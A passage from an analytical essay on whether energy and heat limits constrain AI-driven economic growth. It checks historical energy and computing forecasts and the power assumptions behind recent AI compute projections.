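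That is less than some believers assume. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the Earth could support 100 trillion humanoid robots using 100 watts each, or 10,000 terawatts in total. Binder's panels could not supply that much even if they covered every forest, farm and city.

Some elements would run short much earlier. At 100 terawatts, Binder's design would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain, though seawater contains plenty of iodine and other designs might do without caesium. By his own figures, the world's known copper resources would run out when panels covered less than a third of the land, although he writes that copper would become a constraint only once they covered most of it. Because the panels last only a year, their owners would have to recover nearly all the metal every year or mine more.

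Davidson and Hadshar reply, much as Julian Simon did, that people have always found ways around shortages of materials. They add that a capable machine needn't depend on rare elements, since the human body consists mainly of common ones such as carbon and oxygen. This argument is reasonable for the long run, but redesigning a battery or opening a mine takes too long for the supply to double in 16 days.

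*The Limits to Growth* made a broader version of the objection half a century ago, and people now apply it to AI. *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that rebound effects will outweigh efficiency gains, that faster product cycles will consume more materials, and that rapidly tightening physical constraints therefore rule out explosive growth. Growth on a finite planet must end, but whether it ends early enough to prevent an explosion depends on how much growth is possible before it reaches those constraints.

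### The time to a ceiling

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, give a simple way to calculate this. If present energy use is D and it grows at a continuous rate r, after t years it will be D × e^(rt). Setting that equal to a ceiling C and solving for t gives

t = ln(C/D) / r

Each year, the Earth intercepts about 5.47 million exajoules of sunlight (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), about 8,600 times the roughly 633 exajoules people use from all sources. World energy use has grown by an average of 2.14% a year since 1964. At that rate, it would equal all the intercepted sunlight in about 420 years. At 15% a year it would take 60 years, and if energy use doubled every year, it would take 13.

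The time it takes for energy use to reach a ceiling depends on the logarithm of the ceiling's size, so the growth rate matters far more than the size. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in the oceans, a possible fuel for fusion reactors, could last 25 billion years at the present rate of energy use. If use grew by 15% a year, it would last 147 years.

### Waste heat

Fusion would run into another limit long before the deuterium ran out, because the planet can shed waste heat only by radiating it into space. According to the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power a surface radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin. If A is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 3.83 million exajoules a year, the extra heat H that would raise its temperature from T₀ to T is

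H = A × ((T/T₀)⁴ − 1)

Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15°C. A rise of one degree would take extra heat equal to 1.4% of the absorbed sunlight, or about 85 times current energy use. Today's energy use therefore warms the planet directly by about a hundredth of a degree, far less than the carbon dioxide from burning fuel does.

| Ceiling | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2.14% growth | Years at 15% growth | Years if use doubles annually |
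|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the surface by 1°C | 85 | 210 | 30 | 6 |
| Waste heat warms the surface by 3°C | 260 | 260 | 37 | 8 |
| Binder's panels cover all land | 300 | 270 | 38 | 8 |
| All sunlight the Earth intercepts | 8,600 | 420 | 60 | 13 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100°C | 11,000 | 430 | 62 | 13 |
| The Sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 1,430 | 204 | 44 |

The calculation leaves out feedbacks, such as a warmer atmosphere holding more water vapour, which traps more heat. Feedbacks would probably more than double the warming, so the first degree could come at around 40 times present energy use. But solar panels on the ground add much less heat than fusion or fossil fuels, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. They still add some heat when they cover pale desert that used to reflect sunlight. Solar power beamed down from satellites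 would add nearly as much heat as fusion.

Tom Murphy, the physicist who writes Do the Math, made this argument well known in 2011. He assumed growth of 2.3% a year because that rate multiplies energy use by ten every century, and found that the Earth's surface would reach boiling point in about 400 years. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post, cites his further result that at the same rate, the Earth would emit as much energy as the Sun by the year 3410. Murphy meant these absurd results to show that growth in energy use has to stop.

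Waste heat would do serious damage long before it boiled the oceans. In 2024, the astrophysicists Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam calculated that if energy use on an Earth-like planet grew by about 1% a year, waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy came from its star or from fuel in the ground.

### Whether AI brings the ceilings within decades

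Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could shorten these periods drastically. They write that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that its demand has grown by 15% a year over the last five years. From these figures they project that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. They also calculate that at 15% growth the surface would reach 100°C in 67 years.

Robert Nachtrieb is at MIT's Sloan business school, and Steven Smith is at the rocket company Blue Origin. They call collecting solar energy in space the obvious next step if growth continues, and that would be good business for Blue Origin. This is a reason to check their arithmetic, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

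Their figures for AI are really for data centres of all kinds, as the caption to one of their own graphs makes clear. Many of those data centres store files or stream video. Taking the 1.5% at face value, the time until data centres match all other electricity demand is

t = ln(98.5/1.5) / (0.15 − h)

where h is the growth rate of the other demand. If it does not grow at all, they draw level in 2052. If it grows by 2% a year, as Nachtrieb and Smith assume in their computer simulation, the date is 2056. At 2.9%, their figure for the recent growth of world electricity use, it is 2059.

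Counting only AI could make the date earlier or later. AI-focused data centres used only about 0.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, but their consumption grew by 50% that year. If it kept growing at that pace, AI would match all other electricity demand by about 2039. If it instead tripled every five years, as the IEA projects to 2030, AI would do so in about 2053. These two growth rates give dates 14 years apart, so the date is a weak basis for planning.

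The 67-year figure has a more serious flaw. Nachtrieb and Smith apply the data centres' 15% growth rate to all 633 exajoules of energy that people use, but data centres used only about 1.5 exajoules in 2024, a quarter of 1% of the total. If data centres' energy use grew by 15% a year and all other use by 2%, the surface would take 107 years to reach boiling point, and waste heat would take about 70 years instead of 30 to cause the first degree of warming. The simulation does use separate growth rates, and in it solar panels cover the Earth's surface around 2100.

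They also seem to start from 255 kelvin, the temperature the Earth would have without its greenhouse effect. Starting from the real surface temperature would shorten the 67 years to 62, so this choice matters much less.

*The Kelvin Limit* calls 67 years an upper bound because the Earth would become uninhabitable well before its surface reached 100°C. That is right about the temperature, but the formula keeps the growth rate fixed, even though Nachtrieb and Smith mention that expensive electricity, more efficient computing or a shortage of training data might slow AI's growth. The same post calculates, with some irony, that a single AI company might be worth $7.7 quadrillion in 2050 if the trend continued. World output in 2025 was about $209 trillion, so a lack of investment would probably limit growth long before the planet overheated.

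### How long explosive growth could last

Erdil and Besiroglu use similar figures to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Since people use only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, they think fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century. They also calculate that computers on Earth could perform 10^40 FLOP a year, enough to run ten million times as many artificial workers as there are people.

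That last figure requires extremely efficient chips. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, 10^40 FLOP would take about two-fifths of the sunlight the Earth intercepts in a year. At the efficiency of today's data centres, it would take about 1,800 times a full year's sunlight.

The two papers agree about physics and differ mainly over which period matters. If energy use grew by 30% a year along with the economy, waste heat from fusion or other fuels would warm the planet by one degree after 17 years, and Binder's panels would cover all the land after 22 years. Explosive growth could therefore happen but could not last long on Earth unless the economy could grow without using more energy.

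The ecologist Salvador Pueyo expects superintelligence to ease this problem at first. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, Pueyo (2018) imagines extremely advanced AI controlled by companies that compete to grow as fast as they can. The technology would use resources far more efficiently and could recover scarce minerals from waste, though the recovery would take energy. But if growth sped up substantially, the companies might soon use up these gains. The ceiling formula supports this. A tenfold improvement in energy efficiency would postpone a ceiling by 108 years at 2.14% growth, but by only 3.3 years if energy use doubled annually.

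Pueyo thinks progress could continue past that point. When an ecosystem reaches its limits, its total growth levels off, but species that process more information often replace those that process less. Machines could likewise become more capable without becoming more numerous.

In 2022, the astrobiologists Michael Wong and Stuart Bartlett suggested a worse outcome, which they called "asymptotic burnout". They started from research on cities, whose energy use and output grow faster than their population. Left unchecked, such growth would become infinite within a finite time, so a city has to keep innovating to avoid a crisis, and each innovation has to come sooner than the last. Wong and Bartlett think a civilisation that has become one global city will eventually face crises faster than it can innovate, and will then collapse unless it has already chosen stability over growth.

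AI might help by speeding up innovation, but it could also bring the crises closer by speeding up growth. The hypothesis remains speculative because nobody has seen a planetary civilisation go through this process. It also concerns a civilisation already growing extremely fast, so it gives no reason to think such growth could never begin.

Planetary ceilings on energy use would limit how large a machine civilisation could become, but an intelligence explosion could begin far below them. Forethought suggests that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise to between 10% and 30%. Even 10% would run more than 300 million brain equivalents at 1 kilowatt each, over thirty times the number of human researchers, without any increase in the world's energy use.

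## How past forecasts about energy and technology turned out

Forecasts of when energy use will reach a limit depend mostly on the growth rates they assume. People have made similar assumptions about reactors, computers and solar panels since the 1950s, and enough time has passed to check many of them. So far, forecasts that computing would overwhelm the power supply have been wrong, and so have promises of almost free energy.

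### The internet and coal

In May 1999, the columnist Peter Huber and the technology analyst Mark Mills published an article in Forbes called "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints the article with the argument that followed. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 290 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 8% of American electricity, and that all computers and chips together used 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect the digital economy to take half the grid's output within a decade. Even starting from 13%, the digital economy's electricity use would have had to grow by about 18% a year.

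Huber and Mills multiplied the number of machines by the power they thought each one drew. They assumed that a typical PC and its accessories drew 1,000 watts for 12 hours a week, which comes to 624 kilowatt-hours a year, but they put the figure at about 1,000.

Jonathan Koomey, the researcher behind Koomey's law, and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the estimate by going through Mills's underlying report item by item (Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues, 1999, *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*).

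| Equipment | Mills's estimate (billion kilowatt-hours a year) | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframes at large internet companies | 72 | 5.5 |
| Other web servers | 52 | 2.1 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 |
| Office PCs | 44 | 7.2 |
| Home PCs | 31 | 5 |

Mills had assumed that an ordinary mainframe used as much power as a supercomputer. He had also counted each website as a separate server, although one server can host dozens of sites. Koomey and colleagues concluded that his total was about eight times too high, which would put the internet's share of American electricity use at around 1%.

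Mills replied to his critics that a 1995 government survey had found that computers in commercial buildings used 4% of the country's electricity, close to his model's 6% for all computers that year. But *Energy End-Use Forecasting*, a web page describing later work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, puts the share for all American office equipment at about 2%. In a reply to Mills that the laboratory published in August 2000, Koomey wrote that the alleged explosive growth "simply does not show up in the data".

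The 1999 memo tested only Mills's starting figure, but his forecast failed too. NASEO (2026), the association of American state energy officials, contrasts the forecast with an estimate that data centres used about 2% of US electricity in 2010. The estimate leaves out PCs and networks, but they could not have made up the difference. Lewis (2009), in *Mark Mills*, still asked whether Mills had been a prophet, given how many electronic devices people were buying.

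Both sides had interests at stake. A group funded by coal suppliers sponsored part of Mills's research, and his main opponent, the energy analyst Amory Lovins, had long campaigned for efficiency. Lovins was right that better equipment would hold down computers' electricity use. But he also wrote that fuel cells, renewables and other small generators were beginning to turn large power stations "into toast". Coal has since declined in America, but large gas-fired stations are now the country's biggest source of electricity, and fuel cells supply very little.

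In 1995, Koomey and his colleagues made the best forecast in this dispute, though it attracted the least attention. They predicted how much electricity office equipment would use in 2000, by counting machines, measuring their power and estimating their hours of use. For the equipment they could compare, actual use was within 15% of the prediction. Their laboratory attributed the gap to people leaving more computers and printers on overnight than it had expected.

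### Forecasts based on data traffic

Later forecasters often started with the amount of data people would send instead of the number of machines. Andrae and Edler (2015), in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, estimated how much electricity each unit of data needed in 2010. They then assumed how fast traffic would grow and how fast equipment would become more efficient. For data centres, the calculation amounts to

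electricity in 2030 = traffic in 2030 × electricity per unit in 2010 × efficiency gains

In the middle case, traffic reaches 107,000 exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) and each exabyte takes 0.14 terawatt-hours at 2010 efficiency. Efficiency improves by 10% a year until 2021 and by 5% afterwards:

107,000 × 0.14 × 0.9^11 × 0.95^9 ≈ 2,960 terawatt-hours

| Case | Traffic in 2030 (exabytes) | Yearly efficiency gain until 2021 | Data centres' electricity in 2030 (terawatt-hours) |
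|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 80,000 | 15% | 1,140 |
| Expected | 107,000 | 10% | 2,960 |
| Worst | 156,000 | 5% | 7,940 |

The middle figure would be 7.5% of the world's electricity, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. With phones, televisions and networks included, the forecast share for communication technology ranged from 8% to 51%. Andrae and Edler thought cost would probably prevent the worst case, and expected the outcome to lie between the other two cases.

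For data centres, even the best case now looks slightly too high. The IEA projects 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, despite an AI boom that few foresaw in 2015. Most of the error came from the efficiency assumption. If efficiency improved by 20% a year throughout the forecast period, the middle case would fall from 2,960 terawatt-hours to about 170.

Electricity use often does not rise in proportion to data traffic. Mytton explains in *How much energy do data centers use?* that a network device's power depends on the number and speed of its ports, so sending more data through it may use hardly any more electricity. He considers it a common error to project future electricity use from past energy use per unit of data. Anders Andrae has lowered his forecasts since 2015, but DatacenterDynamics' *Episode 3 Anders Andrae Huawei Technologies* reports that the old figures still often appear out of context.

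Another forecast proved wrong even sooner. In 2018 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials suggested that AI in data centres could use 10% to 15% of the world's electricity within a few years, as it recalls in *Sustainable abundant energy for AI*. In 2025, AI-focused data centres used about 0.5%.

### The warning about 2040

*Rebooting the IT Revolution* (2015), by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, warned that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produced. Of these forecasts, it comes closest to the claim that energy will stop the Singularity, and people still cite it.

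Power Magazine explains that the warning depended on a calculation that used the energy efficiency of computers at the time. According to EEPower's *Running out of power for data centers*, this was about 10^-14 joules per bit change. The world uses roughly 6 × 10^20 joules a year, enough for 6 × 10^34 such changes. If chips became 1,000 times more efficient, the same computing would need a thousandth of the world's energy.

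The semiconductor industry was asking for research money. A Semiconductor Industry Association press release presented the 2015 report as a call for a large research programme. The Semiconductor Research Corporation's *Interim Report for the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020) repeated the concern about energy and asked the US government for an extra $3.4 billion a year for research. Zhirnov (2021), in *Decadal Plan for Semiconductors*, called for computing to become more than a million times more energy-efficient.

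A million-fold gain would be very hard to get from better switches alone. The 2015 benchmark was about 3.4 million times the Landauer limit, but a reliable conventional switch needs around 64 times that limit, which leaves room for about a 50,000-fold gain. Engineers would have to find the rest by using fewer switching operations for each task. The warning is therefore reasonable as an argument for research.

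The forecast that computing would use all the world's energy by 2040 is far off course. Data centres used about 0.3% of the world's energy in 2025. To use all of it by 2040, they would have to increase their consumption by 48% a year for 15 years. They increased it by 17% in 2025. Counting phones, laptops and networks would lower the required rate, but not by enough to make 2040 plausible.

### Why data centres' electricity use stayed flat

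In the 2010s, data centres did far more computing with almost the same amount of electricity. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, counted the world's data-centre equipment and estimated how much power each type used. They found that consumption rose only slightly, from 194 terawatt-hours in 2010 to 205 in 2018.

Their co-author Koomey (2020) reports in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* that the number of computing tasks running in data centres grew 6.5-fold over the same period. If each task had kept using as much electricity as in 2010, the total would have reached about 1,260 terawatt-hours.

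Much of the saving came from using servers more fully, since many had run a single program and sat idle most of the time. Software that lets several programs share a machine cut the number of servers needed per task to a fifth, so 6.5 times as many tasks required only 1.3 times as many servers. Operators also moved work from small server rooms to very large data centres, which waste less electricity on cooling. The energy used to store a terabyte of data fell almost tenfold.

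Masanet and colleagues found enough remaining potential for efficiency gains to keep electricity use roughly flat through one more doubling in demand, if companies and governments pursued it. At the growth rate of the 2010s, demand would double in about three years, so even their optimistic case ran only to about 2021. Tasoff (2020), in *The World's Data Plan*, reports that the researchers warned against complacency. People who cited the study as proof that efficiency would always cancel growth left out these caveats.

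Some of the savings could happen only once. *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025) gives figures that show this for cooling. In 2007, a typical large data centre used 150 units of electricity for cooling for every 100 its servers used. By 2024 that had fallen to 56, which cut the building's total use by 38%. Reducing cooling to 10 units would save another 29%, but eliminating the rest would save only 9%. Similarly, once an operator has given idle servers enough work to keep them busy, it cannot repeat that saving.

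AI then added a new kind of demand. Berkeley Lab estimated in a 2024 report to Congress that American data centres used about 60 terawatt-hours a year from 2014 to 2016, 76 in 2018 and 176 in 2023. Electricity use by servers with AI accelerators rose from less than 2 terawatt-hours in 2017 to more than 40 in 2023, but ordinary servers and their cooling still accounted for much of the total growth.

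### Projections since the AI boom

The end of the flat period surprised official forecasters too. In 2016, Berkeley Lab expected American data centres to use 73 terawatt-hours in 2020, but their annual use had passed that level by 2018. The lab's 2024 report projected that they would use between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 6.7% to 12% of American electricity. They used about 180 terawatt-hours in 2024, so reaching the lower figure would require growth of 16% a year, and reaching the upper one 34%.

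In 2017 the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected data centres' electricity use to grow by only 3% between 2014 and 2020. In January 2024 it projected that data centres and cryptocurrency together would use 620 to 1,050 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, with a central estimate of about 800. If data centres' use grows by 17% again in 2026, it will reach about 570 TWh. Adding the 110 TWh that the IEA estimated for cryptocurrency in 2022 gives roughly 680 TWh, within the projected range but below the central estimate.

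In April 2025 the IEA projected that data centres alone would use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, and a year later it projected 950. Its central projection implies that growth will slow modestly, from 17% in 2025 to about 14% a year. If growth continued at 17%, the 2030 total would be about 1,060 terawatt-hours.

In a May 2025 paper hosted by Stanford University, Lovins warned that exaggerated forecasts could lead investors to waste hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and power plants. He cited estimates of data centres' worldwide electricity use in 2030 that differed sevenfold. In Texas, requests for new power connections had more than doubled in a year to 99 gigawatts, above the state's record peak demand of 85.5 gigawatts.

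His main concern is that power stations last much longer than the forecasts used to justify them. A plant may take 20 to 30 years to pay for itself, while he expects the energy an AI system needs for each answer to fall by about 75% a year. AI use would then have to quadruple every year to keep electricity demand constant. He suggests that regulators make developers guarantee their electricity payments with bonds or insurance, so that households do not pay for plants nobody needs.

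Lovins compares the boom with the panic of 1999 and says power companies built hundreds of unneeded plants after that panic. Deregulation and expectations of cheap gas encouraged the construction, as well as Mills's forecast. Lovins also says the forecast was for 2020, but the article said "within the next decade".

A more important weakness of the comparison is that Mills greatly overestimated how much electricity computers were already using, whereas today's projections start from much better data, and some developers have chips they cannot plug in. Lovins also put AI at only 11% of data centres' power use in 2025. The IEA's figures imply about a third, though the two may define AI use differently. The consumption of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% that year, so if energy per answer did fall by 75%, people must have used about six times as much AI. Some speculative projects will probably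 fail, but Lovins's warning gives little reason to expect AI's electricity use to stop growing soon.

### Energy too cheap to meter

Optimists about technology have also made bad forecasts. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He gave no calculation, and some historians think he had fusion in mind. Seven decades later, American households pay about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, and nuclear power supplies roughly 9% of the world's electricity.

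People who expected cheap uranium were right, because reactor fuel costs less than a cent per kilowatt-hour, but the power station is expensive. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion for 2.2 gigawatts, or nearly $16,000 per kilowatt. If the owners have to recover 8% of the construction cost each year and the reactors run 90% of the time, that adds about 16 cents to each kilowatt-hour. Customers would still have to pay for power lines even if generation were free.

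In a 2011 interview with the American broadcaster PBS, Ray Kurzweil said that solar energy had been doubling every two years for 20 years. He said it was eight doublings, or 16 years, from meeting all the world's energy needs, which implies a date of 2027.

Eight doublings multiply a quantity by 256, so Kurzweil's starting share must have been about 0.4%. Solar panels produced about 0.3% of the world's electricity in 2011, but a much smaller share of its total energy, most of which comes directly from fuel. The two-year doubling also fits the preceding decade better than the 1990s, when solar power grew more slowly.

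Solar generation grew from about 65 terawatt-hours in 2011 to roughly 2,700 in 2025, doubling every 2.6 years on average. That year it supplied close to 9% of the world's electricity but only about 1.5% of all energy, or 4% if each unit of solar electricity is counted as the larger amount of fuel a power station would have burned to produce the same electricity.

Kurzweil's date is clearly wrong, but he was closer than someone who expected solar power to remain insignificant. If solar generation kept doubling every 2.6 years, it would match the world's present energy use between about 2037 and 2041, depending on how you count the fuel it replaces. That growth rate is a demanding assumption, and people would also have to replace engines, boilers and furnaces with electric ones and store far more electricity for nights and winters.

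### Solar costs and the learning curve

Solar power grew so quickly largely because it became cheap. Its cost has followed a learning curve, also called Wright's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a regular percentage each time cumulative production doubles. With a fall of 20% per doubling, the cost after n doublings is

cost = starting cost × 0.8^n

Suppose a panel costs $1 per watt at the start, and the price falls 20% each time the total number of panels ever made doubles. The price is 80 cents after one doubling, 64 cents after two, and about 11 cents after ten, when manufacturers have made 1,024 times as many panels in total. Ten doublings take 20 years if the total doubles every two years, and 40 if it doubles every four.

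Our World in Data puts the learning rate for solar panels at about 20%, with the inflation-adjusted price falling from $106 per watt in 1976 to 38 cents in 2019. Engineers improved the panels, factories grew larger, and governments in Germany, China and elsewhere paid for much of the early demand. The learning rate does not show how much each of these contributed. It also covers only the panels, while land, labour and grid connections may become cheaper more slowly or not at all.

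Other technologies have no such curve. Nuclear power stations in America and France became more expensive as companies built more of them, partly because designs and safety rules kept changing. A reactor is a large construction project that takes years, whereas a factory can make millions of identical solar panels and improve the process as it goes.

Energy agencies were slow to recognise how fast solar power was growing. In 2009 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world would have 244 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016 and had more than ten times as much by the end of 2025. For years the IEA's scenarios showed annual installations staying roughly level, even as actual installations kept rising. The agency says its scenarios explore the effects of particular policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of any one scenario,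 but governments and investors used them as forecasts, and the errors were nearly always underestimates.

Rupert Way, Matthew Ives, Penny Mealy and J. Doyne Farmer measured a similar bias in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022). They examined 2,905 projections of solar costs for the decade after 2010, from models that climate researchers use. The projected fall in costs averaged 2.6% a year and never exceeded 6%. Costs actually fell by about 15% a year.

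Way and his colleagues made their own forecasts with a method that researchers had tested on about 50 technologies. The researchers used only the data available at some past date to forecast the following years, then compared the forecast with what happened. Repeating this thousands of times showed how large the errors usually are, which gives a realistic range for new forecasts. In a simple version, costs follow the learning curve but also move up or down by a random amount each year. If these random changes are typically 15%, they combine to about 47% over ten years, because the typical combined size of independent changes grows with the square root of time. A central forecast of 20 cents would then have a likely range of about 12 to 32 cents.

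One study found that replacing fossil fuels quickly would probably save the world trillions of dollars compared with continuing to use them. Its method assumes that technologies will keep developing as they have in the past, which is uncertain because quick replacement would require a growth rate that no energy source has sustained at such a scale.

### Why the same mistakes recur

Most of the failed forecasts held constant something that was about to change, or assumed that something slow could change quickly.

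| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome so far | Main mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss, 1954 | Household electricity too cheap to meter within a generation | About 17 cents per kilowatt-hour in America | Ignored the cost of power stations and lines |
| Huber and Mills, 1999 | Digital economy uses half of American electricity within a decade | Data centres used about 2% in 2010 | Inflated starting figures |
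| IEA, 2009 | 244 gigawatts of solar power in 2030 | Reached in 2016 | Underestimated falling costs |
| Kurzweil, 2011 | Solar power meets all energy needs by 2027 | 1.5% to 4% in 2025 | Extended a short period of rapid growth |
| Andrae and Edler, 2015 | Data centres use 2,960 terawatt-hours in 2030 | 485 in 2025 | Assumed slow efficiency gains |
| Semiconductor Industry Association, 2015 | Computing needs more than the world's energy by 2040 | Data centres used 0.3% in 2025 | Held efficiency fixed |

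Huber and Mills wrote that web traffic was doubling every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown about a trillion-fold in ten years, whereas doubling once a year would have multiplied it by only 1,024. Because exponential growth compounds errors, a forecaster who relies on a few exceptional months can be wrong by a factor of a billion within a decade.

Forecasters also tend to add new uses of energy without subtracting the old ones they replace. Koomey and colleagues pointed out that people were using the internet instead of fax machines, private networks and some television, so part of the internet's electricity use replaced other use. Jevons made a similar mistake when he dismissed petroleum as a substitute for coal, and many peak-oil writers underestimated shale. But substitution can also increase energy use, as it probably will when people replace a web search with a long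 task for an AI agent.

Optimists more often forget how slowly owners replace power stations and furnaces. A new chip design can spread through data centres in a few years, so improving a computer's efficiency is easier than changing the source of its electricity.

The most accurate forecast of computing's electricity use, made by Koomey in 1995, covered only five years and relied on measurements of actual machines. Few forecasts of the Singularity can do the same, because they cover decades and depend on machines nobody has built. A forecaster can still test the method on past data, as Way and his colleagues did, and show how the predicted date changes with different assumptions about efficiency and growth.

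## How forecasts of AI progress take energy into account

People who forecast AI progress usually start from computing power, and some also estimate how much electricity it would need. Their estimates for the largest AI project of 2030 range from 4 to 100 gigawatts. Most of that gap comes from different assumptions about chips. The date a forecaster predicts often depends less on electricity than on how fast software improves.

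### From gigawatts to a date

Available power limits how many chips a developer can run. The chips perform a certain amount of computation, more computation produces a more capable AI system, and the forecaster estimates when such a system will reach some chosen level of ability. For a single training run,

compute = power × running time × FLOP per joule

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) applies this to Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. With cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in total. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so Epoch AI projected a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, 5,000 times as large. It expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and training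 runs to last three times as long:

27 megawatts × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 gigawatts. If training runs still lasted 72 days in 2030, the answer would be 17.

A forecaster also has to estimate how much power one developer could get. Epoch AI expected American data centres to have a capacity of 90 gigawatts in 2030. It subtracted 60 for uses other than AI, gave the largest company a third of the remaining 30, and assumed that the company would devote 80% of its share to one training run, or 8 gigawatts. Small changes in the assumptions matter because the 30 is the difference between two larger guesses. If other uses grew by 11% a year instead of 8%, only about 21 gigawatts would remain for AI, and the training run would get 5.5. Epoch AI's full range was 2 to 45 gigawatts.

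Future power demand from data centres is uncertain even with lists of announced projects. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts that American data centres will need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025. But the bank expects only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next year or two to open on time.

Inferring ability from compute is even harder. Epoch AI's projected 2030 model would exceed GPT-4 in compute by about the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2, which wrote rudimentary text in 2019. That comparison does not show which jobs the 2030 model could do.

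The forecaster must then estimate how much compute human-level AI requires. If compute grows fourfold a year, a threefold error in the power estimate shifts the predicted date by less than ten months. Carlsmith's plausible estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by a factor of 10,000, which shifts the date by almost seven years at the same growth rate. Better electricity forecasts therefore make the predicted date only slightly more precise.

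### What well-known forecasts assume about power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an especially bold power forecast in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). A cluster is a group of chips that work together, for example on one training run. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the computing figures for the *AI 2027* scenario. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which AI gradually takes over work and some of the extra output pays for more chips.

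| Forecast | Power | Date | Is power the main limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 6 gigawatts for one training run | 2030 | Probably, followed by chip production |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 100 gigawatts for one cluster | 2030 | Probably, but natural gas could solve it |
| Dean, 2025 | 10 gigawatts for the leading company, about 60 for all AI | December 2027 | No, memory and chip packaging are |
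| *GATE*, 2025 | No forecast, but a heat limit of about 1,700 terawatts | None | Only near the heat limit |

Epoch AI and Aschenbrenner expected fairly similar amounts of computing in 2030. His cluster would have the computing power of 100 million H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, these would perform about 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, less than twice Epoch AI's figure. His estimate of the electricity needed was higher partly because he assumed that each H100's worth of computing would need a kilowatt throughout the decade. With the fourfold improvement in chips that Epoch AI expected, his cluster would need 25 gigawatts instead of 100. Epoch AI also assumed lower-precision arithmetic and longer training runs, which account for most of the remaining difference in power.

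Aschenbrenner thought power was probably the biggest constraint on supply, but that the United States could overcome it with natural gas. He calculated that 100 gigawatts would take about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year, and power plants costing roughly $100 billion. His figures for gas output imply at least 1,400 wells, a minor difference. The power plants are a bigger problem, because they would cost $300 billion at today's $3,000 per kilowatt and turbines are scarce.

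He also thought that a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would probably be enough for human-level AI, and he associated that sum with roughly 10 gigawatts. His main prediction would therefore not change if the 100-gigawatt cluster were not built.

Dean worked in the opposite direction, from chips to power. He expected chip production to grow 1.65-fold a year, limited by high-bandwidth memory and by the packaging that connects memory to processors. Chips would also improve 1.35-fold a year, so the world's AI computing would grow about 2.25-fold. He then multiplied the number of chips by the power each would need. The American share came to 50 gigawatts, less than 4% of the country's generating capacity. That comparison understates the difficulty, because most of that capacity already serves other customers.

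In Dean's forecast for late 2027, the leading company uses 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. If power divides in the same proportion as compute, the copies need about 600 megawatts, less than one very large data centre uses. Their experiments take another 35% of the compute, or 3.5 gigawatts on the same assumption. The scenario's assumptions about software are more open to doubt than its assumptions about electricity.

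*GATE* has no separate limit for power stations or grid connections in its account of how computing capacity grows. It assumes that chips cost more when companies add them faster. If a year's new chips add a fraction g to the existing stock, the cost per chip rises by a factor of

((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × g)

where a and χ determine how severe the bottlenecks are. As an example, let a be 1 and χ be 3. Adding 10% to the stock then raises the cost per chip by 10%, while adding 200% makes each chip 4.3 times as expensive.

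Epoch AI justifies this formula mainly by the time it takes to build chip factories, but users could set a higher cost to represent scarce turbines. Even then, an investor in *GATE* with enough money can always buy faster growth, whereas a developer waiting for a grid operator's study cannot.

The only explicit energy ceiling in that part of *GATE* is waste heat. Epoch AI multiplied 1% of the sunlight reaching the Earth by Ho and colleagues' efficiency limit for conventional chips, and got 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. That is about 200 million times what 30 gigawatts of AI data centres can do at present efficiency. A model with such a high ceiling can help explore how AI might affect the economy, but it is poor evidence that a lack of power won't delay AI this decade.

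### How the power forecasts have fared

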